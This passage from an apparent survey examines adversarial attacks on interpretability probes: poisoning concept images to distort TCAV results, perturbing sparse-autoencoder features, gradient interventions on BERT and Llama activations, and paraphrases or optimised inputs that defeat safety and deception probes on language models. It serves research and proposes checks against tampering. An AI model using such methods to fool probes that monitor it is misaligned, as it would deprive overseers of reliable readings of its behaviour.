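Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model that used all 54 layers. Zhang and colleagues attacked a different model, so Fort's result does not contradict their 13.6%, but neither figure supports the original 48%.

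Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the model. At a lecture, he showed two images that the attack had altered within the proper budget and asked the audience to choose from a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the model's new answers, which were a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. This is weak evidence because it comes from two small images and a short list of options, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked meaningful. But if a probe's reading changes in the same way as people's judgments, the probe has arguably not made a mistake. Researchers can check whether people's judgments change by showing them a sample of the attacked inputs.

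### What a probe study has to report

Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can satisfy every item on a checklist and still be ineffective. A checklist can nevertheless show whether a reader has enough information to interpret a result. For an attack on a probe, a study should report:

- whether the attack targets the model's answer, the probe or both, which class of inputs it changes, and what the attacker knows
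- the backbone, the layer and how the probe combines activations from different positions or tokens
- the norm, ε and the scale of the input values
- the loss, and whether its gradient passes through the probe
- the number of steps, step size and restarts, and the number of gradients averaged at each step if the system is random
- the probe's accuracy on the same inputs without an attack, and under noise of equal size
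- for a monitor, the threshold, the clean data used to set it, the false-positive rate, and recall before and after the attack
- robust accuracy at several values of ε, with an input counted as broken if any of the attacks succeeds
- the number of inputs and the margin of error
- the results of checks for gradient masking, including a planted-example test where one is possible
- the largest perturbation found when a separate program compares the saved inputs with the originals

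## Attacks on the examples used to train a concept probe

The attacks described so far change the input to a trained probe. An attacker can instead change the examples used to train it. Researchers have mainly studied these attacks on a probing method for image models that often needs only a few dozen pictures of a concept.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes affect how a network recognises zebras, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear probe at one layer to separate them. The probe's weight vector, *w*, is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped side. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes, *v* = *w*/‖*w*‖₂.

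As with any probe, high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the concept. To test whether it does, Kim and colleagues measure how the zebra score responds when the activation shifts slightly along *v*. If *z*ₖ(*h*) is the network's score for class *k* as a function of the activation *h*, the sensitivity for an image *x* is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*z*ₖ(*h*(*x*)) · *v*

This gradient is with respect to the activation, so it depends on the layers above the probe, whereas an attack on the probe backpropagates through the layers below it.

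The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images for which *S*(*x*) is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that on 90% of zebra images, a small push in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score. A TCAV score near 0.5 indicates no consistent effect, and one near 0 means the push would lower the class score on nearly all images. The size of the effect doesn't change the TCAV score, so a concept that raises the class score by a tiny amount on every image gets a 1.

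The result also depends on whether *v* represents stripes. Suppose the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, 1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), so the sensitivity is 2. If bad examples change the CAV to (−0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity becomes −1. The photograph now counts as evidence against stripes, although neither the photograph nor the network has changed.

### Variation without an attack

A CAV depends on the random photographs as well as the concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another just by drawing different random images. They show that the variance of the CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. The variance of the TCAV score may not fall in the same way, because an image with a sensitivity of almost zero can switch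 between counting as 1 and 0 when the CAV changes direction very slightly.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces this all-or-nothing count with Φ(α*S*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α controls how steeply it rises. An image whose sensitivity *S* is near zero then counts as about one half. This makes borderline scores more stable, but it wouldn't correct a CAV that an attacker has turned far enough to make the sensitivities clearly wrong.

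Kim and colleagues deal with the variation by retraining the CAV, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They keep a concept only if a *t*-test shows that its average TCAV score differs from 0.5. However, every run uses the same concept images, so tampering with them affects all the runs, and a false association can pass the test because it appears consistently.

### Turning the direction

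Brown and Kvinge exploit this dependence in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021; published 2023). The attacker averages the activations of some reference images to get a centroid *μ*, then uses PGD to alter each concept image within an ℓ∞ budget so that its activation moves towards *μ*. Sabour and colleagues had similarly made one image's activation mimic another's.

The untargeted attack uses reference images unrelated to the concept and is meant to make an important concept look unimportant. The targeted attack uses reference images of a different concept and is meant to make the CAV behave like that concept's CAV.

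The effect is easiest to follow with a simple kind of CAV that Schnoor and colleagues describe, the average activation of the concept images minus that of the random images. Call these averages *μ*_C and *μ*_N. If the attack moves every concept activation a fraction *t* of the way to *μ*, the new vector, before scaling, is

(1 − *t*)(*μ*_C − *μ*_N) + *t*(*μ* − *μ*_N)

In the targeted attack, *μ* − *μ*_N is the direction of the target concept, so the CAV turns towards it. Suppose the directions for corgis and honeycombs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and *t* is 0.7. The corgi CAV becomes (0.3, 0.7), which has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the honeycomb direction.

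In the untargeted attack, *μ* is close to the average of all random images, so the attack mostly shrinks the difference between the concept images and the random ones. This makes the CAV depend more on which random images the analyst happened to draw. Suppose the true difference for stripes is (1, 0) and the choice of random images adds a sampling error of (0, 0.2). The CAV is then 11 degrees away from the true direction. With *t* = 0.9, the stripes contribute only 0.1 while the sampling error is still 0.2, so the angle grows to 63 degrees.

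Brown and Kvinge trained their CAVs by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages, so these calculations are only a rough guide to their results.

### Stripes, scales and corgis

The main experiments used InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The attacks ran for 20 PGD steps with ε = 8/255. Each texture concept had 40 images from a public texture collection. The untargeted attack used a centroid computed from 1,000 random ImageNet images. Brown and Kvinge trained each CAV against 70 sets of 50 random images, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of random images but not the choice of concept images.

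They report a "magnitude" version of the TCAV score, defined as the average sensitivity over the images the model assigns to the class. A value of 0.69 therefore doesn't mean that 69% of zebra images were sensitive to stripes. The table shows the scores for stripes and zebras, from earlier to later layers. The last column gives the range over seven attacks, each designed for a different layer.

| Layer | Original concept images | Gaussian noise added | Attacked |
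|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.17–0.37 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.29–0.40 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.19–0.35 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.18–0.44 |

Every attack lowered the score at every layer. At mixed4a and mixed4b, noise had almost no effect, so the drop there came from the direction of the perturbation. At mixed3b, noise alone caused about half of the drop. These comparisons are fair only if the noise was about as large as the perturbations.

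Untargeted attacks also made scales look less important for recognising snakes, although for green snakes the score at mixed3b fell only marginally. In the targeted experiments, Brown and Kvinge moved images of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures towards the centroid of a honeycomb texture. All three concepts' scores for the class "honeycomb" rose above their original values at every layer tested. An analyst who trusted these scores would conclude that the network uses the concept of a corgi to recognise honeycombs. The plot of these results has no noise baseline, but there is no obvious reason why random noise would push three unrelated concepts towards the same class.

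The attacker doesn't need to know which layer the analyst will examine. The score at mixed3a was 0.29 after an attack designed for that layer and 0.17 after one designed for mixed3b. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's attacks on single probes had little effect on distant layers, but Brown and Kvinge's attack moves the whole activation, which may explain why it also works at later layers. It doesn't explain why attacks designed for later layers also worked at earlier ones.

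The attack also transferred to other networks, though less reliably. Brown and Kvinge altered the striped images using InceptionV1, then used them to train CAVs on MobileNetV2 and a Vision Transformer. The stripe scores for zebras fell significantly at every tested layer except one block of the Vision Transformer. They call this transfer "moderate" and tested it on one concept and one class.

### How much noise alone can do

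The same altered images affect faceted feature visualisation, a method that generates a picture to show what one unit of a network responds to. Some units respond to several unrelated things, so the method uses a CAV to steer the picture towards one of them. It searches for an image *x* that maximises

*f*ᵢ(*x*) + *v* · (*h*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*ᵢ)

where *f*ᵢ is the unit's activation, ∇*f*ᵢ is its gradient with respect to *h*, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With a CAV for stripes, the picture should be a striped pattern that activates the unit.

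Brown and Kvinge generated such pictures for every channel in four layers of InceptionV1. They compared sets of these pictures using a version of the Fréchet Inception distance, which is small when another network produces similar features for both sets. They made two ordinary sets, using different clean concept images and random images for each. The table shows how far the other sets were from each of these two.

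| Pictures compared | Distance from ordinary set 1 | Distance from ordinary set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The other ordinary set | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| No CAV | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Gaussian noise on the concept images | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Attacked concept images | 1.39 | 1.34 |

The attacked pictures differ from the ordinary ones about five times as much as the ordinary sets differ from each other, but noise produces distances only 0.18 and 0.20 smaller than the attack does. The distance between the noise pictures and the attacked pictures is 0.36, not much more than the ordinary variation of 0.26. These distances don't add up like lengths along a line, so noise can't be said to explain exactly 87% of the effect. The experiment gives little evidence that the attack's carefully chosen direction matters much for these pictures. It mainly shows that the visualisation method is fragile, which Brown and Kvinge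 also conclude from the noise results.

Noise may have such a large effect because only the concept images were noisy, while the random images were clean. A classifier trained to separate the two sets can partly rely on the noise instead of the stripes, which turns its weight vector towards noise. A PGD perturbation could also give the classifier a cue of this kind. Researchers could test this explanation by adding the same kind of noise to both sets. If the distances then fell, much of the apparent fragility would come from the mismatch between the sets.

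### Who could tamper with the examples

Brown and Kvinge assume an attacker who has the model or a similar one, and who can read and replace the concept images before or after the analyst collects them. The maintainer of a shared image collection would have this access, as would an employee who prepares data for an audit. Someone who only posts altered pictures online would find the attack harder but could still succeed, because concept images sometimes come from the web. Kim and colleagues, for example, collected some of their concepts as sets of 30 pictures from an image search engine.

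An attacker might want to discredit a good model or protect a bad one. In Brown and Kvinge's example, people may stop trusting a stop-sign classifier if "red" appears unimportant to it or "blue sky" appears important. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to one network's "apron" class. A company that wanted to hide a similar bias could give an auditor altered images for "female" that make the association disappear. Both attacks are hypothetical, and the experiments show only that such tampering could work.

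Inspecting the images by eye is a weak check because changes of 8/255 are hard to see. Comparing cryptographic hashes of the files with a trusted record would catch any change made after the record was created, but not images that were already altered when the analyst downloaded them. Kim and colleagues also suggest generating an image that strongly activates a CAV, to confirm that it shows the intended concept. Brown and Kvinge tried this on attacked CAVs for stripes, honeycombs and scales. Apart from odd colours, the generated images still resembled the original concepts, so this check would probably have missed the attack.

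Testing the CAV's classifier on new concept images from an independent source should work better. If the attack has turned the "striped" direction towards something else, the classifier will probably do worse on clean striped images. The source needs to be independent because a classifier trained on one part of the suspect collection could score well on the rest if the attacker altered all of it in the same way.

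An analyst can also train a second CAV on the independent images and compare the two directions. A mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering, since Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which CAVs for the same concept from different datasets had low cosine similarity. The analyst therefore needs several clean sets to learn how much untampered CAVs differ. Even without an attacker, a TCAV result that changes with the choice of stripe images is a poor basis for a conclusion about the network.

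### Concepts without example images

Sparse autoencoders learn their features from large amounts of unlabelled data, so an attacker has no small set of concept images to corrupt but can still change the input. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much changing one token can alter the features that a text activates in a language model. The tests used two sizes of Gemma 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with short texts such as news headlines and harmful requests. A gradient-guided search chose each new token.

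The researchers measured the overlap between two texts' lists of most active features. In the main tests, changing one token reduced a text's overlap with its original version to roughly 20–30%. When the aim was to imitate an unrelated text, the overlap with that text nearly doubled. The researchers also tried to switch individual features on or off. They succeeded for over 60% of the selected features and for about 90% when switching them off, but they could not switch on the features that were least active on the original text.

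Harmless edits had a considerable effect, but a much smaller one than the attack. Replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 66–73%, depending on the model and autoencoder, and did not switch any of the selected features. Some of the difference may reflect real changes in meaning, because the news headlines were only five to ten tokens long, and an arbitrary new token, unlike a synonym, can change what such a short text is about.

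Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the model's activations, for broad concepts such as "harmful" and "positive sentiment", to see whether the activations themselves had changed. On the attacked texts, the probes' rate of missed positives rose by at most 4.5 percentage points and in several cases not at all. The activations evidently still contained the information, even though the list of active features had changed substantially. One likely reason is that a sparse autoencoder keeps only the features that pass a cutoff. If two features have strengths of 1.00 and 0.99 and only one can stay active, a tiny change in the activation can change which one does.

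But the search selected tokens only for their effect on the autoencoder's features, so the result doesn't show that linear probes are more robust than sparse autoencoders. A fair comparison would attack both directly with the same budget.

In an exploratory test, Stevinson and colleagues attacked images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), and a CLIP classifier misclassified all of them. They then replaced the activation at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Accuracy on the attacked images rose only to 1–2% at layers 2, 5 and 8, and to 11% at layer 11. With random noise instead of an attack, accuracy stayed at 98% at the three earlier layers and fell to 85% at layer 11.

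They interpret this as a sign that the autoencoder's features preserve the attack's effect and are therefore suitable for studying it. Accuracy alone can't establish that, because the classifier would also give wrong answers if the autoencoder reconstructed attacked activations badly. A stronger test would check whether the classifier gives the same wrong answer after reconstruction as before.

Two papers from 2026 use sparse autoencoders to defend against attacks. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that passing a language model's activations through a sparse autoencoder made a gradient-based search for adversarial text less effective. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* uses them to detect altered images in vision-language models. Using a set of clean and attacked images, it ranks features by their relevance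 to attacks and keeps the highest-ranked. The autoencoder needs no labels, but choosing the features again depends on examples that someone could tamper with.

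## Perturbing activations directly to test what a probe has found

Researchers can test Belinkov's caution that a model may never use the information a probe decodes. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that a probe's accuracy for a property does not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

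Gradient attacks can test whether a model uses a property by changing the property instead of deleting it. The experimenter runs FGSM or PGD on the activation until the probe predicts another value, passes the perturbed activation to the remaining layers, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match. For example, if the experimenter changes the probe's prediction for the subject of a sentence from singular to plural, a model that uses this information should switch the verb from "locks" to "lock". TCAV also tests whether a model uses a concept, but with a tiny change along a concept direction, while the attack makes a change large enough to alter the probe's prediction.

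### From the input to the activation

The allowed region now surrounds the activation *h* instead of the input *x*. If *g* is the probe, *z*′ the value it should report and *L* its loss for that value, FGSM computes

*h*′ = *h* − ε · sign(∇ₕ*L*(*g*(*h*), *z*′)), so that ‖*h*′ − *h*‖∞ ≤ ε

PGD also applies to activations, with its projection centred on *h* instead of the input. The gradient passes through the probe but not through the backbone. For a linear probe, the gradient is a multiple of *w*, so one FGSM step changes the score by exactly ε‖*w*‖₁, and PGD cannot change it more. PGD can have an advantage only when the probe is a small neural network.

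The three-input network from the earlier examples shows why the outcome needs careful interpretation. Its activation is (0.25, 0.15), the probe's weights are (2, −1), and the model outputs "yes" if the two entries add up to more than 0.29. An FGSM step with ε = 0.12 changes the activation to (0.13, 0.27). The probe's score drops from 0.35 to −0.01, so it classifies the concept as absent. The entries still add up to 0.40, so the model's score is unchanged.

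An ℓ2 step along the weights brings the probe's score to zero at (0.11, 0.22) and lowers the model's score from 0.11 to 0.04. This makes the model seem to depend on the concept, although it seemed to ignore it under the other norm.

### A competence score for BERT

In *What if This Modified That?* (2021), Tucker, Qian and Levy adjusted activations by gradient descent until the probe's output changed, without limiting how far the activations could move. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, added the limit ε to reduce damage to other information. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that fill in a missing word, on 14 tasks about relations between words. In "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", for example, the model should name a category that lasers belong to, such as "device".

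For each relation, they trained a small neural network on final-layer activations to tell whether the relation holds between the gap and a candidate word. They then used FGSM with ε = 0.1 to change the activation at the gap. They chose the final layer because the model predicts the missing word only from the gap's activation there, and because later layers can sometimes recover the original information after a change in an earlier layer.

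Davies and colleagues define a competent model as one whose predictions change when they attack the relation that the task is about, and stay the same when they attack any of the other 13. The competence score averages over all 14 attacks, using the share of top predictions that change for the relevant relation and the share that stay the same for each of the others. BERT averaged 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334, compared with 0.071 for a hypothetical model whose predictions change under every attack. They conclude that both models are partly competent, since both use the right relation but also rely on irrelevant word associations. This reliance may explain why small changes to a prompt can make the models fail.

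That baseline makes the scores look better than they are. By the same formula, a model whose predictions never changed would score 13/14, or 0.93. BERT's score of 0.381 implies that attacks on irrelevant relations left only 33% to 41% of its top predictions unchanged. BERT may really depend on those relations, or FGSM may have damaged information unrelated to them.

The score also depends on ε. Smaller values changed the predictions on only a few test examples, which would push the score towards 0.93, while at 0.3 even random perturbations did considerable damage. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa therefore assumes that ε = 0.1 is an equally large change in both. The model with the higher competence score on a task did tend to be the more accurate one, but the correlation of 0.51 across 14 tasks falls just short of the usual standard for significance (*p* = 0.064).

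### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

An experimenter has to know what a perturbation changed in order to separate a model's use of a concept from side effects. Canby, Davies and others (2024) studied this in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, using BERT and Wikipedia sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target concept was the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy". The perturbation was supposed to leave unchanged the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys", which doesn't affect the correct verb form.

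They measured each method's effect with validation probes, which they trained on separate data and never attacked. They also removed the correlation between the two concepts from that data, so that a probe for one could not rely on the other.

- **Completeness** measures how fully the target concept has changed. For a switch from singular to plural, it is the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural" afterwards.
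- **Selectivity** measures how far other concepts stay the same. It is 1 minus the shift in the validation probe's probabilities for the other concept, divided by the largest shift possible. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the shift is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67.
- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*). Doing nothing gives perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, and the harmonic mean keeps its score low.

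Reliability here describes the intervention, not the truth of a probe's readings.

The table gives the final-layer results, with each method at its most reliable setting. For the three gradient attacks, that was ε = 0.112.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
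| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

FGSM usually changed the validation probe's output to the new number for the subject, but it also shifted the output for the other noun by 60% of the maximum possible. This may be partly because Canby and colleagues left the natural correlation between the two nouns in the data for the attacked probes. If a probe relies partly on "keys" to predict the number of "boy", its gradient points partly towards changing "keys".

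FGSM surprisingly beats PGD here, even though PGD is better at fooling the probe it attacks. Completeness depends on a separate validation probe, and PGD may have found perturbations that exploit quirks specific to the attacked probe.

INLP and RLACE are meant to remove the concept instead of changing its value. INLP trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal keeps even the best linear classifier from predicting the concept. For these methods, completeness is 1 if the validation probe gives "singular" and "plural" equal probability. Both methods had little effect on the other noun, but they usually did not bring the two probabilities close to equal.

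AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves the activation to the other side of each classifier's decision boundary. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), Ravfogel and colleagues designed it so that every linear classifier trained on the original activations would predict the chosen value. They describe gradient-based methods as powerful but less controllable, and the selectivity scores for the final layer support this.

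A method's reliability varies with the model and the concept, so experimenters have to measure it for their own case rather than rely on published figures. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, used the same measures and the same collection of sentences on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and found a reliability of 0.42 for FGSM, 0.47 for PGD and 0.77 for AlterRep. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the order reversed, with 0.61 for both attacks and 0.49 for AlterRep. FGSM's reliability on Llama also varied from 0.10 to 1.00 across a set of other grammatical tasks.

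Khorasani and colleagues also propose a method that uses no probe and scored 0.87 on Llama. It follows the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for two words, such as "are" and "is". This avoids the risk that a probe's boundary differs from the one the model uses. But the method changes the model's answer by design, so a changed answer isn't evidence that the model uses the concept. The test must instead check whether the validation probe's reading changes when the answer does.

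### Larger budgets and earlier layers

Canby and colleagues tried 29 values of ε from 0.005 to 5. As ε grew, completeness rose almost to 1 and selectivity fell, so reliability peaked at ε = 0.112. The effect on BERT's choice of verb kept growing after that peak. Without intervention, BERT preferred the correct form 98.6% of the time. AlterRep reduced this almost to zero at most settings, but the gradient attacks could do so only at values of ε above their most reliable one. An experimenter who chooses ε for its effect on behaviour will therefore tend to pick a perturbation that also changes many other things.

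An accuracy near zero suggests that the perturbation did more than scramble the activation. Scrambling would probably leave BERT guessing, and its guesses would still often be right. To be wrong nearly every time, BERT has to select the form that matches the opposite number.

This is still weak evidence that BERT works out the verb from the number of the subject. BERT predicts the verb from the final-layer activation at the gap, and because it is right 98.6% of the time, the subject's number almost always matches the predicted verb's number. The "subject" probe may therefore be detecting the number of the predicted verb. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's last-layer probe was similarly close to the classifier's final layer.

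Earlier layers would give a better test, and the gradient attacks were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, with AlterRep ahead in layers 10 to 12. The highest scores at any layer came from FGSM and PGD at layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT represents grammatical number less linearly in its early and middle layers, so methods that assume straight boundaries miss part of it. However, they measured the effect on BERT's choice of verb only at the final layer.

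### When the probe changes and the behaviour does not

If a perturbation changes the probe's prediction but not the model's behavior, the model may not use the concept, or the perturbation may have fooled only the probe. Tucker, Qian and Levy noted the second possibility and took such cases as a sign that the probe and the model use the activation differently.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this can happen. They trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had found a direction in such activations that affects the model's answers about years, so a failure to change the answer would be due to the probe. They took the activations for two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's value along the probe's direction with the second's. With an ordinary least-squares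 probe, the model's predicted decade hardly changed. Its mean squared distance from the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a ridge probe, whose training penalises large weights, the distance was 7.1.

The reason lies in how a regression assigns its weights. Along each principal direction (one of the uncorrelated directions in which the activations vary), the weight is

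*w* = cov / (σ² + λ/*n*)

where cov is the covariance with the target, σ² the variance of the activations, λ the strength of the penalty and *n* the number of examples. Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A direction that the model uses might have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.5, which gives it a weight of 0.125 without a penalty. Now take an irrelevant direction in which the activations barely vary, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Chance alone gives it a covariance of about 0.0001, but dividing by a variance of 0.0001 turns this into a weight of about 1, roughly nine times as large. With the penalty that worked best on Llama, λ = 10,000, the useful direction keeps a weight of 0.095 and the irrelevant one drops to about 0.0001.

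Emneby and colleagues swapped natural values instead of running FGSM or PGD, but both attacks move activations in directions set by the probe's weights. They can flip an unpenalised probe's prediction by moving the activation in directions that the model ignores and in which natural inputs hardly vary. Their theory covers probes for continuous quantities, and their experiments include only one real language model, so the effect may be smaller for the yes-or-no probes in most studies.

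*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for sparse autoencoder features. Removing features flipped the model's output far more often when both a probe and the output depended on them than when only the probe did, with the same number removed in each case.

Independent probes help to distinguish a concept the model doesn't use from a probe that has been fooled. The experimenter attacks one probe, then tests the changed activation on other probes not used in the attack.

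| Independent probes | Model's behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Old value | Unchanged | The perturbation fooled only the attacked probe |
| New value | Unchanged | The model doesn't use the concept here, or the probes share a flaw |
| Old value | Changed | The perturbation changed something else that the model uses |
| New value | Changed | The model uses the concept, or something that changed with it |

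New training data alone may not make a probe independent enough. Emneby and colleagues also tested a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. The least-squares probe predicted its target on held-out data with about a tenth of the ridge probe's error, yet changing the activation along the least-squares probe's directions had almost no effect on the model. A second least-squares probe trained on new data would probably have relied on the same directions and confirmed the first. The independent probes should therefore differ in their penalty and design as well as their data.

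Even if all the probes agree on the new value, the conclusion that the model doesn't use the information may apply only to one place in the network. The model may have a second copy of the information at another token, or later layers may restore the original value.

### When the behaviour changes too

A change in behaviour doesn't prove that the model uses the probed concept either. At a selectivity of 0.40, the model might be responding to some other concept that the perturbation disturbed. Random noise of equal size is a useful baseline here too. Elazar and colleagues made a similar comparison between removing a property and removing the same number of random directions. But a random direction is unlikely to disturb any particular concept much, so the experimenter also needs selectivity scores for the concepts most likely to affect the answer.

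A deeper problem is that the changed activation may not resemble anything the model would compute from a real input. The budget ε limits how far each entry moves, but it doesn't ensure that the new combination of entries ever occurs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* for methods that copy part of one activation into another. Suppose all natural activations lie within a disc of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc.

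For some interventions, no input can provide an example of the intended result. An English sentence with "boys" in place of "boy" shows what a switch to plural should look like, but no English sentence has a subject without number. Canby and colleagues think this explains the low completeness of INLP and RLACE. The validation probes were trained only on activations of real sentences, so their output on an activation without number may mean little. Davies and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their own method, since a combination of relations they try to create may have no corresponding activation.

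If the sentence can be edited to change the probed property, an experimenter can run the edited version through the model and compare its activation and answer with those from the attack. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) discusses editing inputs this way as an alternative to changing activations directly, which often can't be done without affecting other properties.

An unnatural activation is harmless if it differs from natural ones only in directions that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues call a case "pernicious" when the activation triggers a pathway that natural inputs never use and that happens to produce the expected answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models so that they knew which interventions relied on them. The distance from a changed activation to its nearest natural neighbour did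 not identify these interventions. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway produced activations that were, if anything, closer to natural ones than the rest did.

Liu and Chen also found that interventions trained to change the model's answer tended to use the planted pathways. FGSM and PGD attacks on a probe should be less prone to this, because their objective doesn't include the answer. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on an unnatural pathway. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one verb-agreement test, which deliberately kept the intervention out of the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

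## Tests on safety probes in language models and image generators

Most of the attacks described so far changed every pixel of an image slightly. A safety probe on a language model usually has to deal with text, and an attacker can't make such small changes to words, so results from image classifiers are a poor guide to how well the probe would resist attack. Direct tests of safety probes with FGSM or PGD are rare, and the most informative one was on an image generator.

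### Why PGD does not apply directly to text

A language model receives text as a list of integers, each identifying a token in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding layer replaces each integer with a vector, and the rest of the network computes with these vectors, as *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) describes. The score therefore has a gradient with respect to the vectors but not the integers, which cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. *PerturbScore* (2023) notes that an attacker can add a continuous perturbation directly to an image, but in a language model only to the output of the embedding layer.

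Someone with access to a model's internals can run PGD on its token embeddings. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) limits each perturbation to a ball of radius ε around the token's embedding. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) notes that once text is embedded, the rest of the network is vulnerable to the same types of attack as an image classifier. But the perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to any text. Suppose "dog" has the embedding (1, 0) and "cat" has (0.8, 0.6). An FGSM step of 0.1 might move "dog" to (0.9, 0.1), which isn't the embedding of any word. The nearest word is still "dog", so converting the vector back to text undoes the attack.

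*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports this effect in real models. Its perturbations changed the embeddings on every task tested, but the nearest token was always the original one.

An attacker who can only type text has to swap whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ ways to fill five positions, too many to try. The gradient is only a rough guide because it is reliable only near the current embedding, and the replacement token's embedding may be far away.

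A swap also has a large effect where it occurs. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, made single-letter typos in prompts to three language models. At the changed token, the activation turned by 43° to 56° on average, while its length stayed about the same. A turn of 50° moves an activation by 85% of its length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Even a minimal text edit therefore causes a large change at one token and small changes after it, unlike an ℓ∞ perturbation, which spreads small changes across the whole image.

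These obstacles make attacks on text harder to compute, but probes are still vulnerable. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that optimised inputs can defeat probes on a language model's activations, as Kumar (2026) recounts in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*.

### What counts as a small change to a sentence

Researchers who attack images can state the size of a perturbation with a norm and an ε, but sentences have no agreed equivalent. Counting edited words doesn't work well, because adding "not" is a small edit that reverses a statement, while a good paraphrase can replace most of the words and keep the meaning. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari instead measured distance in a second network's activations. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewriting test inputs, used a separate language model to judge whether two versions meant the same. *LLM Knowledge is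 Brittle* (2025) includes negation among its "semantically-preserving transformations", although negation reverses a statement's truth value.

Calling a probe "robust to paraphrase" means little without a description of the paraphrases. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty" direction that had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question in five models. AUROC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions were paraphrased by changing words, changing sentence structure or translating them into another language and back. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also tested paraphrases, using probes for whether an answer is correct, and found an AUROC of 0.926 on unseen questions. However, its paraphrases only put a short phrase such as "To be precise" in front of an unchanged answer. The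 probes and training data differ too, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

### Where PGD does apply

These problems don't arise with image inputs. Image files also store whole numbers, but rounding a perturbed pixel value changes it by at most half a level, while a budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight levels. An attacker can therefore run ordinary PGD on an image given to a multimodal model, as Rajaram and colleagues did with LLaVA-Next.

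*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) tested a safety defence on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision against Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack, and MI-FGSM, which repeats FGSM with momentum. The paper reports that neither attack significantly compromised the defence. However, the defence is not a probe, so the result doesn't show whether a probe on the same models would keep working under these attacks.

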